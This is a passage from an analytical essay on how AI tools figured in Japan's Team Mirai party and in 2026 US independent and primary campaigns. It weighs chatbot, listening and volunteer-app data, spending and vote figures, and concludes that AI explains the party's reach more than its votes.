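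The party did the same nationally in 2025. Its chatbot, AI Anno, gave 24,309 answers during the upper-house campaign, according to *Team MIRAI 2025 Various Data* (2025), a set of notes on the party's results. Voters could also phone the chatbot on a number the party printed in *みらいを選ぼう* ("Choose Mirai"), its notice in the official election bulletin. They made 1,350 calls, averaging just over three minutes each. Answering all 24,309 questions at three minutes each would take a person about 1,200 hours, equivalent to seven people working full time for a month.

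Chai and Crabtree (2026) write in *The Untold Story of Japan's Election* that after the party published its chatbot's code, people found a list of terms the chatbot would not discuss in detail. Such a list makes embarrassing replies less likely, but this one also showed voters which subjects the party preferred to avoid. Critics also objected that AI Anno ran on Claude, an American model. They worried that information could leak abroad and that a foreign company's rules would limit what Japanese politicians could do.

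### Collecting opinions

Anno calls his approach "broad listening". In a talk that Shoto (2025) summarises in *Colab Conf*, he described a cycle in which a party collects and groups people's opinions, works with them to improve the ideas, explains the result to the public and then starts again.

The party's AI Interview tool carries out the first step. Staff choose a topic, set up the AI interviewer and post a link on social media. The interviewer begins with a broad question, asks people for their reasons and then raises specific cases. In October 2025 it interviewed one person for 40 minutes about a bill to reduce the number of members of parliament. It asked, for example, what they would think if the cuts fell only on proportional seats. The person did not want to go into the details and insisted that parliament should shrink to show that it could reform itself.

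The party publishes all the interviews anonymously and uses AI to summarise them. For this bill, the AI condensed more than 36,000 messages into 13 findings, with references to what individual people had written. Doing this by hand would take a team of researchers weeks.

By early December 2025 the tool had recorded more than 8,200 interviews and about 5,000 hours, which is two and a half years of work for a full-time interviewer. That averages 37 minutes per interview, but Schneier and Sanders say most conversations were short, so the total may include a lot of time when people had left the page open without using it.

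Anno also lets the public edit his manifesto. In 2024 he put it on GitHub, a website where programmers propose changes to each other's code. One user suggested public funding to vaccinate pregnant women against RSV, a respiratory virus, and the proposal was in the manifesto a day later. But few voters know how to use GitHub, so the party added a chatbot called Idobata. Voters tell it in ordinary language what they would change, and it writes and files the proposal.

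The table combines the 2024 figures in *Team MIRAI 2025 Various Data* with later ones from Schneier and Sanders.

| How people suggested changes | Suggestions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, 2024 | 104 | 85 | 82% |
| GitHub directly, 2025 | about 200 | 158 | about 80% |
| Chatbot, 2025 | about 9,500 | 190 | 2% |

The party received about 90 times as many suggestions in 2025 as in 2024 but accepted only four times as many. AI had made it much easier to suggest a change but not to decide whether the change was a good idea. By the July 2025 election the party had 8,559 suggestions, which would take one person more than 700 hours to read at five minutes each.

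The 2% figure understates how useful the chatbot was. Many suggestions probably repeated each other, and by July staff had drawn on another 95 that they did not adopt directly. Some of the changes people made through GitHub were only technical fixes.

Anno decides which proposals to accept. He told Schneier and Sanders that the people who use these tools may not be typical voters, so he treats their comments as a source of ideas rather than counting them as votes. His other reason for not counting them is that one person can submit many. In an interview with Cho (2026), *일본 정당 팀미라이 대표 안노 타카히로*, he said the party planned to use Japan's national ID system to prevent this. As in the Five Star Movement, the leadership still chooses the questions and makes the final decisions, but Team Mirai does not claim that its members run the party.

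### Volunteers, software and money

Team Mirai had only about 2,600 members in February 2026. To encourage its supporters to do more, it uses an app called Action Board, which gives them points for tasks such as sharing a post, handing out leaflets or putting up posters, and ranks them on a leaderboard. By late November 2025, more than 19,000 people had completed over 240,000 tasks, or about 13 each. Just before the 2026 election, the app recorded about 100,000 tasks a day, according to *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*.

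Action Board hands out jobs and thanks people for doing them, which a local organiser would otherwise do. But it needs little AI. Following the party on social media also earns points, so the number of tasks completed is a poor measure of how much campaigning people did.

AI may have helped the party most with work that voters never saw. Its small team writes much of its software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and Anno was still lead engineer on some products after he entered parliament. One of these products, Mirai Gikai, has a page for every bill in parliament, with a summary, the party's position and a chatbot that answers questions. It got 440,000 views in its first two days. A new party would normally have to pay a contractor to build something like this or do without it.

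Using AI, Team Mirai still had to pay for election deposits, advertising and staff. Its first accounts show that its headquarters spent ¥186 million (about $1.2 million) in 2025, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *チームみらい本部、初の収支報告で支出1億8619万円* (2026). Election deposits took ¥45 million and online advertising ¥41 million, together almost half the total. The advertising figure includes more than ¥14 million paid to X in the last few days before the July vote. Staff cost another ¥35 million. The categories that include software and servers came to only about ¥6 million, though the engineers' pay would come under staff.

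So even a party with its own AI engineers had to buy advertising to get people's attention. Individual donors supplied 59% of its income, and Anno lent it ¥20 million. It still spent little by Japanese standards. Sanseito, a far-right party that has also grown quickly, spent ¥1.35 billion in the same year, seven times as much.

### Why people voted for it

AI was already central to Anno's campaigns in 2024 and 2025, when he won 2.3% of the vote in Tokyo and his party won 2.6% nationally, so it can't easily explain why the party's share rose to 6.9% seven months later. Voters had asked the chatbot nearly 39,000 questions by the time of the 2026 election, about 60% more than in the 2025 campaign, while the party's vote grew by about 160%. Policy suggestions fell from 8,559 to about 6,200. These counts may not cover exactly the same software, but they do not suggest that a surge in AI use produced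 the surge in votes.

Too few people used the chatbot for it to have won many votes directly. Even if 39,000 different people had asked the 39,000 questions and all had then voted for Team Mirai, they would have made up only 1% of its vote.

Tax is a more convincing explanation. Prices were voters' main worry, and parties from the Communists to Sanseito promised to cut the consumption tax on food. Takaichi said she would speed up discussions on it. Chai and Crabtree write that Team Mirai was the only party to reject a cut outright, proposing lower social insurance payments and tax relief for families with children instead. That made it the only choice for voters who worried about Japan's debt, and there were probably quite a few of them. In a survey of 50 economists, 88% disagreed that removing the tax on food would help the economy.

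The party's listening tools may have made it more confident in this position, since it reviewed dozens of public suggestions on the subject before the election and kept its policy. But a party can notice without AI that all its rivals are competing for the same voters.

The party's voters also fit this explanation. *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* associates the party with young, urban voters, but exit polls cited by The Star found that it did particularly well among urban people in their 40s and 50s. People of that age have paid social insurance for decades and are more likely to have children than voters in their 20s. The party also won 11% of voters who did not identify with any party and so had no party loyalty to overcome.

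Anno was an advantage, though he was far less famous than Beppe Grillo. In the 2025 upper-house election, voters could write down either a party or one of its candidates. Of those who wrote down a Team Mirai candidate, 94% chose Anno. But five in six of the party's voters wrote its name rather than his, only two months after he founded it.

Ordinary online video also reached many more people than the chatbot. The party's official YouTube videos had 7.9 million views by July 2025, compared with about 272,000 for AI Anno. Some people may have watched because a candidate with an AI double was unusual, so AI could have won votes by attracting attention even if few people talked to it, though nobody seems to have measured this. Similar chatbots did little for the American candidates who tried them in 2024.

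Finally, the older opposition parties were collapsing. Two of them, the Constitutional Democrats and Komeito, merged into the Centrist Reform Alliance shortly before the election. According to Brookings' *Japan's thunderbolt election* (2026), the Constitutional Democrats had to drop some of their positions to merge, and the new party confused voters. *A Landslide for Takaichi's LDP* (2026) lists each party's seats, but it counts 172 for the Alliance before the election, while Brookings counts 167.

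| Party | Seats before | Seats after |
|---|---|---|
| Centrist Reform Alliance | 172 | 49 |
| Communist Party | 8 | 4 |
| Reiwa Shinsengumi | 8 | 1 |
| Democratic Party for the People | 26 | 28 |
| Sanseito | 2 | 15 |
| Team Mirai | 0 | 11 |

Many voters therefore wanted an alternative to both the LDP and its old opponents. Sanseito gained 13 seats in the same election with a nationalist message and without organising itself around AI. Brookings treats both parties' gains as a sign of continuing frustration with the establishment. Team Mirai might well have won seats without AI if it had taken the same position on tax.

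However, Team Mirai would first have needed to exist on a national scale. AI better explains how the party got that far with so little money and so few members than why people liked it. Sanseito spent seven times as much as Team Mirai in 2025 but won only four more seats than it did in 2026. That comparison is rough, because the 2025 accounts do not cover the 2026 campaign and Sanseito fell well short of its target of 30 seats. But it is what we would expect if AI had replaced a good part of a conventional party's staff.

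### What has happened since

The party now has 12 members of parliament, including Anno, and about $5 million in public funding, up from roughly $1 million when he held its only seat. With that money, it can hire people for work that once required AI or volunteers.

In October 2026 Team Mirai began publishing its internal targets. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *チームみらいが党の目標「OKR」を公開* (2026) reports the party's progress one month into a three-month period. Its software had collected 2,741 of a planned 10,000 public comments, which is close to schedule. But the party had held none of its 20 planned public events and only one of 12 planned interviews with experts on bills. It had not yet put any of the session's most important bills through its full process of listening and revision. One month is too short to judge, but the party was progressing faster with the parts of its work that software can do.

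It has also started to build a local organisation and has announced its first candidate for a local election. The earlier online parties mostly struggled at this stage. Anno seems to have studied them. When he promised in October to publish videos of the meetings where his party decides how to vote on bills, he mentioned that the Czech Pirates had restricted their once-public online forum to members and registered supporters in 2024.

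Rivals are adopting the tools, most of which are free for anyone to copy. The Democratic Party for the People has launched its own Action Board, and Anno says the LDP has agreed to use Mirai Gikai and Marumie, an app that shows how a party spends its money. Anno is encouraging this normalisation. He told Cho that seats are only a means to an end, and that his party's greatest success would be for other parties and local governments to use its systems. But if they do, Team Mirai will have to give voters other reasons to choose it.

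Team Mirai may also face more competition from newcomers, as new parties sprang up across Japan in the summer of 2026, according to Izumi (2026) in *野党再編の"起爆剤"か？*. In August the government decided to cut the consumption tax on food from 8% to 1% for two years, and Anno restated his opposition, J-CAST News reports in *チームみらい・安野貴博党首「消費税減税には、一貫して反対してきました」* (2026). The party can still speak for voters who dislike the cut, but reversing a tax cut is harder than opposing one before it is adopted.

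A change in the electoral rules could do more damage. In October 2026, negotiators from the LDP and two other parties agreed on a plan to abolish 31 of the 176 proportional seats, according to J-CAST News's *「新人や新しい政党が出てきにくくなる」安野貴博氏、比例31削減に反対* (2026). Anno objected that this would make it harder for new people and parties to emerge. If Team Mirai's seats had been cut in proportion, it would have won nine in February instead of 11. The plan would also change the formula for allocating the remaining seats so that they match votes more closely. Anno supports that change, which could offset part of the loss, but he argues that the plan as a whole would widen the gap between votes and seats.

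## Challengers and independents in the 2026 US elections

The US Congress has no proportional seats, so newcomers must finish first in a state or district. In 2026 the best-known independents all lost, including those backed by a group that had used AI to look for winnable seats. Challengers within the major parties did better, and ten of them beat sitting House members for their party's nomination. There is little evidence that AI explains either result.

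### The Independent Center's plan

The Independent Center is a nonprofit that studies and works with voters who identify with neither major party. In late 2025, it planned to find about ten House candidates by spring 2026 and win at least half of their races. Winning five seats could have denied both parties a majority in a closely divided House, though no new independent had won a House seat in 35 years. Adam Brandon, a senior adviser to the group, said in NPR's *An independent effort says AI is the secret to topple two-party power*, "Without AI, what we're trying to do would be impossible." Brandon used to run FreedomWorks, which helped turn the conservative Tea Party protests into a political force.

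The Center's staff use an AI tool to track what people are discussing, so they can see opinions change between polls. Brett Loyd, the Center's pollster, used it to look for districts with many independents, many young voters and low turnout. He found 40 where independents are the largest group and vote for one of the parties without enthusiasm. These interested him more than districts that swing because different partisans turn out each time.

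The tool then helped look for candidates. It could search LinkedIn for people with suitable careers and interests, or find someone whose volunteering had appeared in a local newspaper. It also suggested where to run. One person who had planned to run in their home district switched to a neighboring one 30 minutes away because the AI rated it a better fit.

Most campaigns use AI to promote a candidate who has already decided to run. The Center was trying to use it earlier, to find people to run, because an independent movement lacks a party's local branches, whose members know who might make a good candidate. But almost no independents have won House seats, so an AI tool has little data on how they do it. It can measure dissatisfaction with the parties, but there is also little data on how often dissatisfied people vote for an independent. Most Americans who call themselves independents usually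 vote for the same party each time.

### Who ran with its support

By July 2026 the plan had shrunk. Joe Manchin, a former senator who had left the Democratic Party, and his daughter Heather launched the Independent Leadership Council to support independents for Congress. It combined Heather's organisation with a political committee led by Brandon, which planned to spend millions on candidates such as Kevin Kiley in California and Bill Hill in Alaska, according to Semafor's *Manchin launches council to elect independents*.

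Eight candidates met donors at a resort in West Virginia. Brandon said each had a path to victory and the group had "over eight figures in commitments", or at least $10 million, according to NPR's *Inside Joe Manchin's new quest to elect more Independents to Congress* (2026). Heather Manchin now spoke of "a handful" of candidates and hoped to get one or two elected. She also called the effort a pilot and an experiment, as Lee (2026) reports in *What Is Joe Manchin’s New Independent Leadership Council?*. Around the end of August, the Council said it had raised $10 million and expected to double that within weeks, according to the Independent Center's *The Independent Movement Is Raising Real Money* (2026). The announcement did not show how much each candidate had received.

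Four candidates had the clearest links to the Center or the Council. Kiley was already a congressman and had left the Republican Party in March. Michael Bridgford, an Iowa businessman, was paying for his own campaign in a district decided by about 800 votes in 2024. Hill was running for Alaska's only House seat. In September, the Council seems to have endorsed Seth Bodnar, the former university president running for the Senate in Montana (Murphy, 2026, *Interest group money rolls in to Montana's congressional races*). AI may have helped the Center assess these races, but the Center didn't need it to find Kiley, and NPR did not name any candidate whom the tool had discovered.

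All four lost. Kiley came first in California's June primary, in which candidates of all parties compete and the top two advance, but he won only 24.3% of the vote. The Democratic candidates together won more than 55%, in a district whose new boundaries favoured their party, and one of them beat him by 15 points in November.

If each of the four candidates had an even chance of winning, as the goal of winning half implies, all four would have lost only one time in 16. With a one-in-ten chance each, all four would have lost about two times in three. A national swing can defeat several candidates at once, which makes four losses more likely than either figure suggests. The results count against the Center's original optimism, but not against the more modest idea that AI can pick better districts than people do.

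If the Center published its list of 40 districts, researchers could test that idea by checking whether independents in those districts did better than the other independents running for the House in 2026. The Center counted 30 to 40 independents in all.

Even one or two wins might have achieved little, because Democrats won a comfortable majority. Matt Salmon, a former congressman who spoke at the July meeting, had said that independents would have influence only if the majority was very thin.

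### Results for independents in Congress

Independent Voter News, a site that covers independents and election reform, followed seven independent campaigns for Congress. The table combines the early results from Shinners (2026), *6 Independents Lost and a 7th Trails in Alaska*, and Shinners (2026), *When Democrats Stepped Aside, Independents Outran Them. But Only Slightly*, with the final count for Alaska.

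| Independent | Race | Vote share | Winner's share | Big parties on the ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Hill | Alaska, House | 48.7% | 51.4% | both |
| Dan Osborn | Nebraska, Senate | 43.6% | 50.4% | Republican |
| Kevin Kiley | California 6th, House | 42.5% | 57.5% | Democrat |
| Brian Bengs | South Dakota, Senate | 39.5% | 60.5% | Republican |
| Seth Bodnar | Montana, Senate | 37.7% | 48.5% | both |
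| Todd Achilles | Idaho, Senate | 33.5% | 56.5% | Republican |
| Mike Thurow | Wisconsin 6th, House | 1.2% | 52.8% | both |

Osborn, Achilles and Bengs had no Democratic opponents because the party's nominees had withdrawn. In Nebraska, Cindy Burbank won the Democratic primary on a promise to step aside for Osborn. Matt Shinners, who wrote both articles, asked whether these independents did better than Democrats would have done in such a good year for the party.

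He started from each state's vote for president in 2024, when Trump won Nebraska by 20.6 points. Early estimates put the Democrats' national margin for the House about 15 points better than in 2024. If Nebraska had moved by the same amount, the Republican would have won by 5.6 points. Osborn lost by 6.8, a margin 1.2 points worse than this benchmark. But his margin was 1.8 points better than that of the Democrat who ran for governor of Nebraska on the same day and lost by 8.6. Osborn's share of the vote was only 1.4 points higher than the Democrat's.

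Achilles had a similar result in Idaho, 1.5 points behind the benchmark and 1.7 ahead of the Democrat for governor. Bengs did worse, losing South Dakota by about 21 points, compared with a benchmark Republican win of 14.2 points by the same method.

We can't conclude much from gaps of one or two points, because states never all swing by the same amount and a governor may be more or less popular than a senator. Neither comparison shows how a Democrat would have done against Osborn's opponent, Senator Pete Ricketts. Democrats stood aside for Osborn, so his result also doesn't show how an independent would do against both parties. The benchmark doesn't account for which campaigns used AI or how much they spent.

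Osborn's 2024 race makes his 2026 result look more disappointing. He ran for Nebraska's other Senate seat that year and lost by 6.7 points, while a Democrat running for the Senate in the same state on the same day lost by 25. McDermott (2026), in *The Independent Strategy Backfired*, calls that gap a reasonable basis for the theory that independents can win where voters dislike Democrats. By 2026 the country had swung about 15 points toward the Democrats, but Osborn lost by almost exactly the same margin. Candidates running as Democrats that year took Senate seats from Republicans in Texas, Kansas, Ohio, Iowa and South Carolina.

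The two advantages may have overlapped. In 2024, Osborn attracted people who disliked Republicans in Washington but would not vote for a Democrat. By 2026, many of them may have been willing to vote for a Democrat anyway, so running as an independent gained him little. Osborn also drew more opposition by then, including spending by the crypto industry.

In *Independents Wrote the 2026 Winning Playbook. Democrats Won on It*, Shinners (2026) argues that voters wanted to oppose the party in power and that independents could not offer them an opposing party's label. He also credits independents with campaigning on living costs and corruption before the winning Democrats did. But Democrats would probably have campaigned on living costs in 2026 even without their example.

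Alaska and Montana show how a third candidate can affect a race under different rules. In Montana, Bodnar and the Democrat, Alani Bankhead, together won 49.7% of the vote, more than the Republican's 48.5%. Not all of Bankhead's voters would have chosen Bodnar, but the result is close to Duverger's example of a majority that loses because it splits its vote.

Alaska reduces this problem by letting voters rank candidates. If nobody wins a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the weakest candidates and transfer their votes to the next choice on each ballot. *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang, 2026) reports that Hill trailed the Republican incumbent, Nick Begich, by 5.8 points on first choices. Of the ballots that ranked the Democrat first, 45% went to Hill, 6% went to Begich, and the rest counted for neither. Transfers cut Begich's lead to 2.7 points.

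Hill, an independent, came closer than any of the others, narrowly losing a statewide race in Alaska. On the same day, the Democrat Mary Peltola beat the Republican incumbent for the state's Senate seat, with just over half of first-choice votes. She had represented the whole state in the House, so her name as well as her party may have helped.

### Independents in state legislatures

Independents did better in smaller races. In November, 28 independents and minor-party nominees won state legislative seats, the most since 1942, according to *More Minor Party and Independents Were Elected to State Legislature This Month* (Winger, 2026).

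Twenty independents appear to have won state legislative seats, compared with twelve in 2024. An early list in Winger (2026), *At Least Twelve Independents Elected to State Legislatures*, includes nine outside Alaska. Final counts added three in New Hampshire (Winger, 2026, *Three Independents Elected to New Hampshire State House*) and raised Alaska's total to eight (Winger, 2026, *Eight Independents Elected to Alaska Legislature*). A reader of Winger's site noted that two of the New Hampshire winners had also run as Democrats, so a stricter count would be eighteen.

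Cheap AI tools should make the most difference in these low-budget races. But the previous high this century was 25 wins, in both 2012 and 2020, before candidates had generative AI. In a country with over 7,000 state legislators, three more wins could easily be chance.

Alaska's rules account for part of the total. All candidates there run in one primary and the top four advance, so independents don't need a party's nomination or a separate petition. Independents won two seats in Alaska's lower house in 2020, six in 2022 and seven in 2026. The 2022 election was the first under this system and took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

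Several of the winners were also experienced politicians with the name recognition that most independents lack. Bryce Edgmon has been speaker of Alaska's lower house, Susannah Whipps has served in the Massachusetts legislature for more than a decade, and Allan Fung was twice the Republican nominee for governor of Rhode Island.

### House incumbents who lost their primaries

Seven Democrats and four Republicans in the House lost their primaries in 2026, about 3% of the members who ran again. The table gives the results from Ballotpedia and the main causes suggested by Ballotpedia, Axios' *2026 is turning into a bloodbath for safe-seat House Democrats* (2026) and Ellis's *Incumbent Defeats Mount As 2026 Primaries Unfold* (2026).

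| Incumbent | Winner | Result | Suggested causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Green (D, Texas) | Christian Menefee | 69.3–30.7 | redistricting, age |
| Julie Johnson (D, Texas) | Colin Allred | 54.0–46.0 | better-known rival, new district |
| Adriano Espaillat (D, New York) | Darializa Avila Chevalier | 49.4–45.9 | challenge from the left |
| Dan Goldman (D, New York) | Brad Lander | 64.1–35.9 | challenge from the left |
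| Diana DeGette (D, Colorado) | Melat Kiros | 49.3–43.5 | challenge from the left |
| Shri Thanedar (D, Michigan) | Donavan McKinney | 51.9–48.1 | challenge from the left, poor local service |
| John Larson (D, Connecticut) | Luke Bronin | 53.5–34.7 | age |
| Dan Crenshaw (R, Texas) | Steve Toth | 55.8–40.7 | challenge from the right |
| Thomas Massie (R, Kentucky) | Ed Gallrein | 54.9–45.1 | Trump's opposition |
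| Andy Ogles (R, Tennessee) | Charlie Hatcher | 53.3–46.7 | campaign-finance scandal, new district |
| Cory Mills (R, Florida) | Ryan Elijah | 47.1–34.2 | ethics investigation |

Redistricting clearly explains only Green's defeat, since a new map put him in the same district as Menefee, another member of the House. Johnson and Ogles also had to run in areas new to them, but they lost to people from outside the House. Excluding Green, ten incumbents lost to such challengers, as many as in 2022. The 2022 primaries were over before ChatGPT came out, so this many incumbents could lose without it.

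The losses were more unusual among Democrats. Axios found only three other election years since 1994 in which at least six House Democrats lost primaries. All three came just after a census, when new maps often force incumbents to run against each other.

Donald Trump's endorsement mattered in some Republican races but not all. He backed Gallrein against Massie, and Julia Letlow against Senator Bill Cassidy, who finished about 20 points behind her and missed the runoff. But Ogles lost despite Trump's support, and Trump endorsed nobody in Crenshaw's primary. His endorsements also cannot explain why seven Democrats lost.

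Demand for younger candidates explains less of the challengers' success than the attention it received might suggest. Ellis counts about a dozen older Democrats whose challengers made age a main issue, and only two of them, Larson and Green, had lost by mid-August. Redistricting also hurt Green, so Larson is the only clear case. He was 78, and his 47-year-old challenger, Bronin, campaigned on the need for a new generation.

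Dissatisfaction with the party establishment seems to explain more of the Democratic results. Four of the seven Democrats lost to challengers on their left, and Axios attributes many of the defeats to ordinary Democrats' growing anger with their leaders. Local reasons also mattered. A senior House Democrat told Axios that Thanedar "didn't do his job" and had neglected constituent services.

### Meckler's prediction and the evidence of AI use

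Mark Meckler had predicted a wave of primary wins by candidates "without big funding". McKinney fits best among these winners, since he beat Thanedar despite being heavily outspent. Kiros and Avila Chevalier may also fit, as neither was an established politician. But all three had endorsements from national or local chapters of the Democratic Socialists of America, whose members can knock on doors for candidates. Bernie Sanders and several other left-wing groups also backed McKinney.

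The other House winners look less like the candidates Meckler had in mind. Allred had already served in Congress, Lander had been New York City's comptroller, and Bronin had been mayor of Hartford. A renewable-energy super PAC spent $2 million to help Hatcher defeat Ogles, and Gallrein won one of the most expensive primaries in the country. At least six of the ten winners from outside the House had held public office, so political experience still seems to matter a lot.

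Three poorly funded winners would not be much of a wave, but Meckler's prediction also covered open seats and lower offices, where candidates with little money may have won without national attention.

Ballotpedia, Axios and Ellis do not mention AI as a cause of any of these defeats. The clearest public example of its use is the Massie race in Kentucky, where both sides had deepfake ads. Some of the winners and some of the incumbents they beat probably also used AI without anyone noticing.

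The margins suggest that any effect AI had was rarely decisive. Only Espaillat and Thanedar lost by less than four points, and the 12 House and Senate incumbents whom Ellis counted lost by an average of 16. A texting agent that wins a few hundred votes cannot explain defeats that large, though better research or advertising could in principle have had a larger effect.

### Why challengers did better inside the parties

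Kiros only had to convince Democrats in Denver to prefer her to DeGette, which they could do without giving up their party. Hill and Osborn had to attract Republicans as well as nearly everyone who would normally vote Democratic.

Independents also depended on decisions by the parties they hoped to replace. Osborn had a clear run only because Nebraska's Democrats wanted him to have one. In May, Democratic leaders in Idaho, South Dakota and Montana were still reluctant to fully embrace independents, and in Montana the Democrat stayed in the race. Newcomers who can compete only if a rival party stands aside still face a high barrier, even if AI does all their campaign work for free.

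The left-wing challengers also had more experienced organisations behind them. Mai Vang, who challenged a Democratic incumbent in California, first heard of Justice Democrats from a documentary about its 2018 candidates, according to Good Morning America (2026). Justice Democrats was among McKinney's supporters. By contrast, the Manchins launched their council just over three months before the election. AI can help a new group find districts quickly, but recruiting local volunteers and building trust take longer.

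This comparison makes primary challengers look more successful than they were. The table of defeated incumbents lists only challengers who won, while Independent Voter News chose its seven independents before the results were known. Many other primary challengers lost, and independents won about 20 state legislative seats. A fair comparison would need the success rate among all candidates in each group and the kind of seat each candidate ran for.

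Neither set of results separates the effect of AI from the national swing, the candidates' own qualities or their opponents' use of the same tools. An organisation could isolate AI's effect by offering a tool to a random half of the candidates who wanted it. But challengers win so rarely that the trial would have to be very large. If the tool raised a typical challenger's chance of winning from 5% to 7%, the trial would need about 2,200 candidates in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only state and local elections have that many candidates.
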